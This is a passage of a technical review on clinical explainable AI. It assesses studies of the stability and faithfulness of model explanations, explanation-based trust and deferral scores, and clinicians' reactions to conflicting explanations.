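Thackshanaramana compared explanations from different types of model, training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, three of them about health. The comparison used only cases in which all five models made the same yes/no prediction. Even so, the rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, and in 76.8% the two models' top three factors differed by at least one.

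Explanations agreed better between two tree-based models (an average correlation of 0.68) than between a tree-based model and the logistic regression (0.42). The paper concludes that the type of model is the main cause of disagreement, but its evidence is weaker than it looks:

- In its key test, retraining XGBoost (a tree-based model) with a new seed gave a correlation of exactly 1, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. With its default settings, XGBoost makes no random choices, so the test probably compared a model with itself.
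- The explanations for the tree-based models came from TreeSHAP and those for the logistic regression from KernelSHAP, so some of the gap may be due to the method.
- Pairs of neural networks had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, not far from the 40–49% for pairs of different types.

### The Explanation Reliability Score

Thackshanaramana also proposes a score for individual cases. The Explanation Reliability Score, R, is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of k models that make the same prediction:

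R = 2 / (k × (k − 1)) × (sum of ρ over all pairs)

If three models predict that a patient will deteriorate and the correlations between their explanations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, R is 0.6. The paper treats an explanation as stable if R is above 0.7, tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable below 0.5.

To test these cut-offs, Thackshanaramana calculated R from four models and checked the explanation from the fifth. Cases with R above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of agreement with the held-out model, compared with 34.1% for those below 0.5. Because the cut-offs came from the same datasets, Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic and warns that it may not work as well elsewhere. The test also measures whether another model would give similar reasons, not whether the prediction is correct.

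Two explanations can be highly correlated and still disagree about the main reason. In the paper's worked example, one model ranks a defendant's prior convictions first and age second, and another reverses them. The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two full lists, but the weights it prints give a correlation of about 0.7.

A hospital with a single model can't calculate R. If someone tries, the published code returns 1, a perfect score.

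### Faithfulness

A tool that gave "lactate, age, respiratory rate" as its reasons for every patient would be perfectly stable and repeatable, and useless. To test faithfulness, researchers change the input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. One such measure is *infidelity*:

infidelity = average of (change implied by the explanation − actual change in output)²

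Suppose the explanation implies that lowering the man's lactate from 5 to 1 would reduce his predicted probability by 0.20. When a developer makes that change, the probability falls only from 0.82 to 0.78. The error is 0.16, and its square, 0.0256, is included in the average. A faithful explanation has an infidelity close to 0.

Watson and colleagues found that consistency across retrained models correlated only weakly with infidelity (0.4) and with sensitivity to small input changes (−0.3). If two versions of a network use different parts of an X-ray, faithful explanations of them should differ. In that case, the inconsistency comes from the models, and a better explanation method would not remove it.

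### Repeatable reasons from language models

A language model writes its reasons as text, so researchers can't compare lists of attribution scores. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions from a set called MedQA, using three measures:

- **Explanation Stability Index**: ask the same question ten times, convert each written rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the similarity over all 45 pairs.
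- **Causal Faithfulness Score**: ask the model which clinical concepts it relied on, remove each one from the question in turn, and calculate the share of removals that change the answer.
- **Perturbation Stability Score**: reword the question three times and calculate the share of versions that get the original answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Stability Index | Same answer in repeated runs | Faithfulness Score | Same answer after rewording |
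|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 0.84 | 96% | 0.23 | 90% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.13 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 0.66 | 92% | 0.33 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 0.89 | 92% | 0.25 | 84% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 0.83 | 83% | 0.28 | 70% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 0.79 | 73% | 0.28 | 49% |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different values for some of these figures.)

Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. MiniMax gave very similar rationales from run to run but had the lowest faithfulness score. DeepSeek-R1 had the least repeatable rationales and the highest faithfulness score.

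A repeatable rationale can be unfaithful because the model may choose its answer one way and justify it another. Bolla and colleagues give the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. A model that has learned the same shortcut could answer "delirium" ten times and write the same textbook justification each time, citing findings that made no difference to its answer. The Stability Index will probably also be fairly high for any model, because two rationales about the same patient share much of their vocabulary even if they rely on different findings.

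Agreement between models' answers is also a poor guide to whether their explanations match. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the average Jaccard overlap between the concepts they cited was 0.088.

The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret than Bolla and colleagues suggest, because the test can count a finding as unused when the model did use it. If fever and a high white cell count each point to infection, removing either one leaves enough evidence for the same answer, so both count as unused. The test also misses a drop in the model's certainty that doesn't change its answer.

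Random variation has the opposite effect. It can raise the faithfulness score, because a changed answer counts as evidence of faithfulness. OpenBioLLM gives its usual answer in 73% of runs, so its answer will change at least 27% of the time when the same question is repeated, which is nearly its entire faithfulness score of 0.28. Bolla and colleagues report no control in which they repeated the question without removing anything, so if they used the same random sampling for this test, part of every model's score is noise. Their worked example also suggests this, because removing "DiGeorge syndrome" changed the answer and counted as evidence of faithfulness, even though the case as printed never mentions the syndrome.

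Both problems affect how to interpret the paper's most striking result, that the faithfulness score was lower for correct answers (0.21) than for incorrect ones (0.40). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts. But the gap could also arise because easy questions often contain several clues that point to the same answer, so removing one changes nothing, while on hard questions a model's answer may be unstable whatever is removed. The results justify checking the reasons a language model gives, but they don't show that three-quarters of those reasons have no effect on its answers.

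### Evidence that pulls both ways

Even a stable and faithful explanation can contain reasons that point in opposite directions. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, measure how much they do. Their method adds up the attribution scores that support the prediction and, separately, those that oppose it:

conflict = 2 × (smaller total) / (support + opposition)

Conflict is 0 if all the evidence points the same way and 1 if the two sides balance. Consider two patients, with evidence measured in log-odds and a decision threshold of 0.5:

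| | Support | Opposition | Net evidence | Predicted probability | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Patient B | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The display would show 0.82 for both. But if the model has overestimated B's supporting evidence by half, so that the true total is 3.0, the evidence would no longer favor predicting deterioration. A's supporting total would have to fall from 1.7 to 0.2 for the same to happen.

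The method also measures stability. It alters the data or refits the model many times and records how often each factor keeps its direction, giving larger factors more weight. Opoku and Banahene then combine the two:

reliable evidence score = (1 − conflict) × stability

If stability is 0.9 for both patients, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.18. Local data are needed to tell whether B's prediction is more likely to be wrong, because high conflict was associated with more errors in the healthcare datasets but fewer in some of the finance datasets.

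Conflict can be high because a model uses closely related inputs, even when the patient's clinical picture isn't mixed. For example, a model that uses both systolic and mean blood pressure might give one a score of +2.0 and the other −1.5, although the two largely measure the same thing. Adding the scores together as a single "blood pressure" factor would leave +0.5 and remove the apparent conflict. Developers should therefore group closely related inputs before calculating conflict.

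### Coherence as judged by clinicians

Clinicians have to judge whether an explanation makes clinical sense, because no formula can determine this. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) ask clinicians to rate the explanation on a four-point scale from "very incoherent" to "very coherent". They advise using several experts and reporting how many chose each rating. If five clinicians chose the top rating and five the bottom one, an average would hide their disagreement.

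CLIX-M is a 14-item checklist for people who develop or evaluate clinical AI tools. It draws on a qualitative study and published research, and Brankovic and colleagues describe it as provisional. Among other things, clinicians rate whether the reasons a tool gives are relevant and whether they can act on them. For example, a long hospital stay may signal a higher risk of deterioration, but a nurse can't do anything about it.

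Several other items ask developers for measurements:

- **Correctness**: the share of explanations that match a known right answer, where one exists.
- **Confidence**: how much each factor's importance varies when developers resample the data or retrain the model.
- **Consistency**: how sensitive explanations are to design choices, how well the main factors agree across a group of patients, and whether factors push in the same direction for each patient.

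Brankovic and colleagues also warn that different factors can reflect the same problem. If one explanation cites respiratory rate and another cites oxygen flow, Jaccard overlap counts this as a disagreement, but a clinician would see that both concern the patient's breathing.

The checklist recommends that clinicians who use explanations in practice judge their coherence, know the limits of the method and the quality of the data, and treat the output only as an adjunct.

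Coherence is the one property in this section that a clinician can judge at the bedside, but her judgment partly depends on whether the explanation agrees with what she already believes. An explanation can also seem coherent and still support a wrong diagnosis, as GPT-4V's did when it called a harmless mole a melanoma in Xu and colleagues' study. Conversely, a nurse could reasonably rate "lactate measured" as an incoherent reason for a man to need intensive care, even if the model used it and it helps predict who will deteriorate, since staff order the test when they are worried about a patient.

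## Is a high-probability prediction less reliable when its explanation is inconsistent?

Suppose the ward tool gives two patients a predicted probability of 0.95. When a developer reruns the explanation several times, the first patient's top three factors are always respiratory rate, blood pressure and lactate, but the second patient's top three are different every time. The second prediction looks less trustworthy, but whether it is depends on why the factors changed.

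Confidence and consistency can combine in four ways:

| | Consistent explanation | Inconsistent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Usually right, although a well-learned shortcut looks the same | The prediction may be wrong, or only the explanation may be unreliable |
| Low confidence | The reasons are steady but weak or conflicting, so another test may help | Neither the answer nor the reasons are firm, but the low confidence is already a reason to check |

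### Why the reasons can change when the answer doesn't

A high-probability prediction may have an inconsistent explanation because the prediction is wrong. If the training data included few similar patients, versions of the tool trained with different random seeds may rely on different inputs, such as the patient's age in one version and his lactate in another. They can all give a high probability without a good basis for it.

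Other causes leave the prediction as reliable as before:

- **Correlated inputs.** One version of the model may use systolic blood pressure and another mean blood pressure, and both may be right about the patient.
- **A noisy explanation method.** Random sampling, as in KernelSHAP, can change the scores from run to run. Larger samples make them steadier.
- **Tiny attributions.** If many factors have scores close to zero, very small fluctuations can reorder them.

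Tiny attributions are especially likely when a model confidently predicts that a rare outcome won't happen. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. If the average prediction on a ward is 0.05, the scores add up to 0.90 for a patient whose prediction is 0.95, but to −0.03 for a patient whose prediction is 0.02. Unless large positive and negative scores cancel out, the second patient's scores will all be close to zero.

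*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations vary when the model and the case stay the same. The researchers ran SHAP five times per case, each time with a new sample of 100 background cases, which SHAP uses to fill in the inputs it treats as absent. They used four datasets: two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. For one type of neural network, at least one of the top three factors differed between two runs in 24–49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

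They then compared confident predictions (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Explanations were generally more stable for the confident predictions, but some still varied at least as much as a randomised baseline.

That baseline is less extreme than it sounds because it starts from one ranking of the factors and shuffles it only moderately. Hwang and colleagues chose the amount of shuffling to match the variation they had observed. Replacing one of the top three factors is enough to exceed the baseline.

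On the larger credit dataset, explanations for several types of model varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Only 6.7% of the borrowers got into serious difficulty with payments, so nearly all the confident predictions must have been low probabilities, which are likely to have tiny attributions. Hwang and colleagues also suggest small attributions as a reason for the pattern, though they say their comparison can't show that the rarity of the outcome caused it. We can therefore infer little from this result about predictions of 0.9 and above.

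High-probability predictions can have unstable explanations too. One loan applicant had a 0.94 predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, yet two of the five runs had no top-three factors in common. The median scores of the four main factors were between 0.038 and 0.055, while the score for loan size ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. This case was unusual, as the typical applicant in that dataset had the same three factors in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

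Much of the instability came from sampling. When Hwang and colleagues used the whole training set as background for the diabetes data, changes in the top three almost disappeared. On the larger credit dataset, increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced these changes from 49% to 19% of comparisons. A developer should therefore try a larger sample before treating an unstable explanation as a warning. The study did not test whether predictions with unstable explanations were wrong more often.

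### When instability would be a warning

To see what a test of this question has to measure, suppose a tool makes 1,000 predictions and gets 92% right. Its explanations are unstable for 45% of the wrong predictions and 15% of the right ones.

| Explanation | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |
| Stable | 44 | 782 | 5.3% |

Predictions with unstable explanations are almost four times as likely to be wrong as those with stable explanations. Still, nearly four in five of them are right, and more than half of all errors have stable explanations. If explanations were unstable for 15% of both wrong and right predictions, the error rate would be 8% whether or not the explanation was stable, and instability would not help identify errors.

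Even the first result might give a clinician no new information. Suppose the tool showed high confidence for 710 of these predictions, of which 20 were wrong, and lower confidence for the other 290, of which 60 were wrong. Suppose also that explanations were unstable only in the lower-confidence group, for 60% of right and wrong predictions alike. The totals would match the table, but the error rate within that group would be 20.7% whether or not the explanation was stable, so instability would add nothing to the confidence score. Instability adds information only if it predicts errors among cases with the same confidence.

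If an unstable explanation does signal a less reliable prediction, how much it raises the chance of an error depends on the model's confidence. In the table, instability is three times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones, so finding it triples the odds of an error. If that factor held at every level of confidence, an unstable explanation would raise the chance of an error from 20% to 43% when the calibrated confidence is 0.80, but only from 2% to 6% when it is 0.98, so the second prediction would still very probably be right.

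### Do unstable explanations go with errors?

Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainability and uncertainty* that developers should measure the uncertainty of explanations as well as predictions. They give two examples in which explanations were less repeatable when the model was wrong.

In the first study, a model looked for coronary artery disease in heart traces (ECGs). The researchers added different kinds of noise and gave higher scores to explanations that kept marking the same parts of the trace as important.

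| Added noise | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Power line interference | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Patient movement | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Electrode movement | 0.83 | 0.48 |

In the second study, a model sorted brain MRI scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour". The researchers repeated each prediction 20 times with random parts of the network switched off and compared the heat maps with the one from the full network. The average correlation was 0.76 for correct predictions and 0.54 for wrong ones. If the correlations roughly follow a bell curve, the reported spread implies that a randomly chosen correct prediction would have more repeatable heat maps than a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% of the time.

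These differences are large, but errors can still be rare among the flagged cases. By the same kind of estimate, a cut-off of 0.65 under patient movement would flag about 74% of the ECG model's wrong predictions and 3% of its right ones. Because the model was 99.6% accurate, more than nine in ten of the flagged predictions would be right.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that a cautious tool could withhold a prediction if its explanation is not repeatable, whatever its confidence. They point out that some wrong predictions had high confidence, but they did not test whether repeatability detected errors that confidence missed. The two measures may overlap a lot. Switching off parts of the network also changes its predictions, and a heat map for one tumour type is likely to shift if the altered network favours another. A developer could measure the change in prediction directly, without a heat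 map.

They also acknowledge that a model can repeatedly find the right part of an image and misinterpret it each time, so a repeatable explanation doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) found that explanation size detected errors about as well as confidence did on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Explanation size is the number of pixels that must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction against small changes to the other pixels. The paper also trained error detectors on explanation size and confidence together. However, explanation size is a different property from consistency, and neither task was clinical.

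### Why the type of model matters

Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026) built DC-XAI, a framework that makes small random changes to a patient's data and checks whether the prediction and the feature attribution stay the same. Based on the result, it assigns the prediction to one of three tiers: accept, accept with caution, or defer. Their paper, *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

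They tested it on predictions of death in hospital, using intensive care records from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. The stability analysis covered 1,000 patients and three types of model:

- With logistic regression, more stable predictions were more accurate.
- XGBoost, a tree-based model, could be stable and wrong.
- With a neural network, accuracy did not rise steadily with stability, and unstable attributions did not consistently go with errors.

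Adejumobi and Adeniya conclude that explanation stability alone can't serve as a universal signal of trust.

How these models work may explain part of the difference. In a logistic regression, the factors' contributions add up to the log-odds, so a patient with several large contributions in one direction gets both a confident prediction and a ranking of factors that small changes in the inputs won't alter. Stable explanations may then predict accuracy mainly because they tend to accompany confident predictions. Tree-based models use cut-offs, such as a lactate above 4. A small change that crosses no cut-off leaves the prediction and its explanation unchanged, even if they are wrong.

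About 11% of MIMIC-IV patients die in hospital, so a sample of 1,000 would contain roughly 110 deaths and probably about as many errors. Dividing those errors among three tiers leaves few in each for comparing error rates, so the pattern for each model needs to be confirmed in more patients. A hospital that adopts such tiers should at least set them separately for each model, and reset them after an update that changes the model type.

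### Checking whether the prediction itself is stable

A simpler test, which doesn't use the explanation, is to alter the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) gives an example with two images, both classified with confidence close to 1. The model's scores varied across altered versions of the misclassified image but agreed across those of the correctly classified one.

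Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this idea on everyday photographs and retinal scans. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a 2-degree rotation or a slight blur, and recorded how often the model kept its answer. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, this measure had an AUROC of 0.508 for detecting errors, hardly better than chance. The margin, which is the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs, had an AUROC of 0.773 and needs no altered images.

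They also derived a reason for this. A change to the image can flip the answer only if:

margin ≤ √2 × shift

The shift is the overall size of the change in the model's raw outputs when the image is altered. If the original outputs are 4 for melanoma and 1 for a mole, the margin between them is 3, and only a shift of at least 2.1 can flip the diagnosis. The margin is known before the image is altered, so consistency can add information only if the shift tends to be larger for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. In the experiments, this tendency was very weak (AUROC 0.515).

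Consistency helped when the image was corrupted in a way that made the model's confidence misleading. With added noise, checking whether blurring the image changed the prediction gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. But the benefit of combining consistency with confidence depended on having labelled examples of the corruption. The gain was about 0.13 when the detector was trained on images with the same type of noise, and 0.009 when it was trained only on clean images.

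On the retinal scans, models often gave stable but wrong answers. Most of the models Kalita and Singh tested were right on about 57–66% of these scans, yet their answers stayed the same under more than 90% of the changes. One model recognised only 12% of scans with drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong answers were as stable as its other answers. Drusen made up 8% of the training images but 25% of the test images, and correcting the models for such differences closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

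*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that similarly accurate diagnostic models disagreed mostly on cases that they often got wrong. A clinician therefore has reason to re-examine a case when a second model makes a different prediction. This finding doesn't apply when the models make the same prediction and differ only in their explanations.

The formula for flipped answers doesn't establish whether a prediction is less reliable when its explanation is inconsistent, either. Two factors can swap places in the explanation while the prediction stays at 0.95. The explanation may therefore carry information that the confidence score lacks, but that information is useful only if it relates to errors.

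### Adding an explanation signal to confidence

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether adding an explanation signal to confidence improves error detection. They measured anatomical plausibility rather than consistency, dividing the share of a heat map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A heat map with 60% of its weight on a chest that fills 40% of the image scores 1.5, while one spread evenly over the image scores 1.

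They trained two neural networks on X-rays from a US research hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the networks flagged were false positives, so there were plenty of errors to detect. The table gives the results for one network's flagged findings. The last column shows the change in AUROC when the researchers added plausibility to an error detector based on confidence and on whether the prediction stayed the same after small changes to the image.

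| Site | Confidence alone | Plausibility alone | Change from adding plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

Plausibility did not meaningfully improve the detector for either network at any site, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi, it made the detector worse for this network. The detector counted plausibility as evidence of error because more plausible heat maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital after adjusting for confidence, whereas in Hanoi they were associated with fewer.

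Plausibility was nearly independent of confidence for flagged findings, so overlap between the two can't explain the result. The heat maps contained information that confidence didn't, but that information was of little use for detecting errors.

The one exception came when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with local labels. Plausibility then improved the detection of missed findings by 0.03–0.05 for both networks at Stanford and by 0.02 for one network in Hanoi. The model was more likely to have missed something when its heat map focused on the chest, perhaps because it had found real evidence that fell just short of its threshold. The analysis was exploratory, and the pattern was absent at the training hospital. The result suggests that explanations can sometimes help to find errors, but only after a hospital has learned from its own cases what they mean there.

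Consistency may still be a better signal than plausibility. A model that relies on a shortcut may produce a plausible heat map every time, and a model given an unfamiliar patient may produce heat maps that all highlight the chest but in different places. Chapagai and colleagues' result makes it risky to assume, without checking, that either signal will help.

### The Mayo Clinic trust score

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic put explanation quality directly into a deferral rule. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), each prediction gets a trust score:

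T = 0.60C + 0.24E + 0.16S

C is the model's calibrated confidence, E is the quality of the explanation and S is its agreement with clinical guidelines. The tool acts on a prediction without human review if T is at least 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − E), so a better explanation both raises the score and lowers the threshold. Moving all the E terms to one side gives an equivalent rule:

0.60C + 0.44E + 0.16S ≥ 0.70

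E scores a written explanation on whether it mentions the patient's data, uses causal words and clinical keywords, is a suitable length and acknowledges uncertainty, not on whether it is consistent. E was also meant to include faithfulness, but that component was zero in every analysis.

Yu and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients. A model predicted whether each patient would stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours, and it was wrong about 222 of them. The rule accepted 765 predictions and sent 235 for review.

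| Sent for review | Errors let through |
|---|---|
| 235 lowest by the trust rule | 141 |
| 235 least confident | 140 |
| 235 at random | 170 |

The trust rule and confidence alone led to the same decision for 99.4% of patients, all but six. When the researchers searched for better weights, they ended up putting all the weight on confidence.

Explanation quality made so little difference because E varied little between patients and had a smaller weight than confidence. With average values of E and S, the rule requires a confidence of about 0.71. A change of one standard deviation in E (0.011) moves that cut-off by less than 0.01. Confidence varied ten times as much as E.

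The 141 errors that passed were 64% of the model's errors. One involved a 77-year-old with normal vital signs and kidney function. The model predicted a short stay with 0.78 confidence, but the patient stayed longer than 72 hours. The number of errors that passed was close to what the confidence scores implied. The predictions that passed had an average confidence of 0.82, which implies an error rate of 18%, and 18.4% were wrong. The explanations could have helped find these errors only if they had contained information that the confidence scores didn't.

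The physicians' ratings don't suggest that E measured anything useful either. Three physicians rated the explanations for 50 cases, and the correlation between E and their ratings of clinical usefulness was −0.15, with a confidence interval of about −0.41 to 0.14. Physicians found the explanations least useful in the cases with the highest average E, partly because E increased with any mention of the patient's data, whether or not it made clinical sense.

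Yu and colleagues describe serious defects in that comparison. The explanations came from a different model, and many were wrong. Almost all listed sodium as increasing the patient's risk, whatever its level, because the program multiplied the model's weight for sodium by the full reading instead of its difference from the average. Some labeled normal or low temperatures as fever. The physicians also knew each patient's outcome and whether the model had been right, which could have influenced their ratings.

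These defects limit what the study can show. An explanation score that hardly varies can't help choose between patients, so the 99.4% agreement isn't evidence against a score that does vary. The ratings also don't show whether E would work on correct explanations. Nobody measured consistency, so an unstable explanation might have identified some of the 141 errors.

The formula would also need to change if E improved. With S at its average, any explanation score above about 0.67 would lower the required confidence below 0.5, the minimum for a yes/no prediction, so even a prediction with 50% confidence would pass.

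### A deferral threshold with an error guarantee

Yu and colleagues recommend using calibrated confidence for individual cases and setting the threshold by the error rate a hospital will accept:

1. Choose an error budget, such as 10% of the predictions that the tool acts on without review.
2. Take past cases with known outcomes and try 26 confidence thresholds from 0.50 to 1.00.
3. For each threshold, test whether the error rate above it is convincingly below the budget, with a stricter standard of proof because there are 26 tests.
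4. Use the lowest threshold that passes. If none passes, send every prediction for review.

This keeps the error rate within the budget with at least 95% probability, as long as new patients resemble past ones. With a budget of 20% and 300 past cases above a threshold, the threshold qualifies only if the tool made no more than about 40 errors in those cases, or 13%.

For long stays, an error budget of 20% let through only 15% of predictions on average, and in half of the trials no threshold passed. For the models that predicted death, a budget of 10% let through 86–97% of predictions. However, only 9–11% of the patients died, so a tool that predicted survival for everyone would meet the budget or come close. The guarantee also treats a missed death and a false alarm as the same error. A hospital could avoid this by setting separate budgets for positive and negative predictions.

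The same procedure offers a fair test of explanation consistency. A developer could run it once with confidence alone and once with a score that combines confidence and consistency. Consistency would be worth including if more predictions passed with the combined score within the same error budget.

A hospital could also check its high-confidence predictions directly. Suppose 3% of them are wrong and instability triples the odds of an error, as in the invented example. About 8.5% of predictions with unstable explanations would be wrong, compared with 2% of the others. Roughly 550 past cases with known outcomes would probably be enough to detect that difference. If instability raised the odds by only 50%, the error rates would be 4.4% and 2.7%, and the hospital would need about 7,000 cases.

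## How do clinicians react when confidence and explanation disagree?

Most tools show one explanation for each prediction, so clinicians can't see that the reasons would change if recalculated. They can notice a conflict only if the tool displays two differing explanations, its one explanation looks wrong to them, or it displays a score for how consistent the explanation is. Researchers have interviewed clinicians about differing explanations and run experiments with incorrect ones. But no published experiment seems to have shown clinicians both a probability and an explanation-consistency score and varied them independently, so the evidence on this question is indirect.

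### Two lists of reasons for a correct alert

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care clinicians in Australia, seven doctors and seven nurses, for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Half had more than 20 years of experience. Eleven had used decision support before, but none of it was AI-driven. The interviews later contributed to the CLIX-M checklist.

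Participants looked at a prototype of a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning system. For each of two patients, they saw the three main factors behind the prediction according to two different explanation methods. For the first patient, Method 1 ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, and Method 2 left it out. For the second, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently. The tool's prediction was correct for both patients.

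Rahman and colleagues conclude that such discrepancies were not a major concern for clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. The interviews suggest why:

- Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and that they would weigh it against everything else they knew.
- Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said of an alert with a poor explanation, "I would probably always take that seriously".
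- Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision. If one list cites breathing and the other blood pressure, the nurse goes to the bedside either way.

This attitude makes sense when responding to an alert takes little effort and carries little risk. The man's predicted probability of deteriorating was 0.82. If disagreement between the two methods triples the odds that the prediction is wrong, his probability falls to about 0.60. A nurse who should call the doctor whenever the risk is above 0.1 should still call. But if the tool were recommending a risky treatment that is worth giving only above 0.7, the disagreement would change the decision. One senior doctor made a similar distinction, trusting such a tool to list the patients to see first but not to choose drugs or doses.

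Three participants, however, warned that ambiguous factors in the explanations could cause confusion. One of them, the senior doctor who had said that disagreement between methods was not an issue, also said that information out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain".

Twelve participants said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking. A senior neonatal doctor preferred Method 2 for one patient because "it fits with my ground truth". If this comment was about the first patient, the doctor preferred the list that had missed the vital sign behind the alarm. Clinicians who see two lists may pick the one they agree with, in which case the disagreement between the lists would not work as a warning.

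The main finding is also hard to quantify, because the published counts show only how many people raised a point at least once. The 11 who did not say that different explanations can support the same decision may still have agreed with it, and the counts don't show how many of the 14 were unconcerned about the discrepancies.

### What the interviews could not test

Rahman and colleagues chose correct predictions to test whether clinicians would reject a good alert over an imperfect explanation. This is a reasonable test for under-reliance, but it can't reveal over-reliance because no participant saw two conflicting lists beside a false alarm.

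A nurse who sees conflicting reasons also can't check whether the alert meets the condition of being accurate, because it will be hours before anyone knows whether the patient will deteriorate. If false alarms are much more common when the lists conflict, the participants' attitude could lead clinicians to ignore a useful warning that the alert may be false.

Eleven participants expected to learn how far to trust the tool by using it repeatedly and comparing its predictions with outcomes. That may be optimistic, since the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues misjudged a worthless AI classification despite immediate feedback, which clinicians rarely get on a ward.

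The display may also have limited the findings. The prototype included a deterioration risk score, but the study did not compare reactions to high and low scores. Six participants wanted the tool to indicate its certainty or possible bias, and one of them asked for "shades of confidence". The interviews therefore suggest that clinicians want both confidence information and explanations, but they do not show which one clinicians would follow if the two conflicted.

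### Correct and incorrect explanations for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an explanation is right and the advice is wrong, or the reverse. Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors with some training in reading chest X-rays, including trainee radiologists but no specialists. Each judged 80 images. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

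Participants saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. Beforehand, three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. This is a measure of clinical correctness, not consistency or faithfulness. Splitting the ratings at the median gives four combinations:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
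|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

An explanation can contain correct information even when the AI's diagnosis is wrong. For example, a heat map might highlight a real shadow on the lung that fits the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia, even though the patient has something else.

Heat maps helped or harmed depending on this match. Participants were 4.9 percentage points less accurate with a misleading or confusing heat map than with the suggestion alone. When they saw both a heat map and text and the explanation was revealing or convincing, they were more accurate than with the suggestion alone. The paper reports this gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. The gain remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but some of the other effects did not.

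Text explanations on their own were more persuasive and less helpful. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heat map. When the AI was wrong but its text contained a lot of correct information, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation.

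The same persuasiveness helped when the AI's answer was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map because they were more willing to accept the answer. Poor heat maps raised more doubt, which was useful only when the AI was wrong.

A doctor who sees a poor explanation can't tell whether it is revealing or confusing, because she doesn't yet know if the AI is right. As with an unstable explanation, how much she should doubt the AI depends on how reliable it usually is. The doubt that helped participants with a 70% accurate AI could lead them to reject a lot of good advice from a more accurate one.

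Kayser and colleagues gave no numerical confidence score, so their experiment can't show whether a high score would have overcome the doubt raised by a poor heat map. The text did convey some certainty, because the model had learned from radiology reports, which use phrases such as "may represent". The researchers treated this wording as part of the explanation and did not vary it separately.

Participants also took about as long over incorrect explanations as over correct ones, which suggests that bad explanations didn't make them check the image more carefully. They may have noticed the problem and quickly dismissed the advice, or they may not have noticed it. With 80 images to judge in about an hour, they had little time to investigate.

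### Why ratings don't settle the matter

After the experiment, participants ranked the four versions of the AI, placing text explanations first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate. Choosing a display by these ratings would have meant choosing text explanations, which led to the most agreement with wrong advice.

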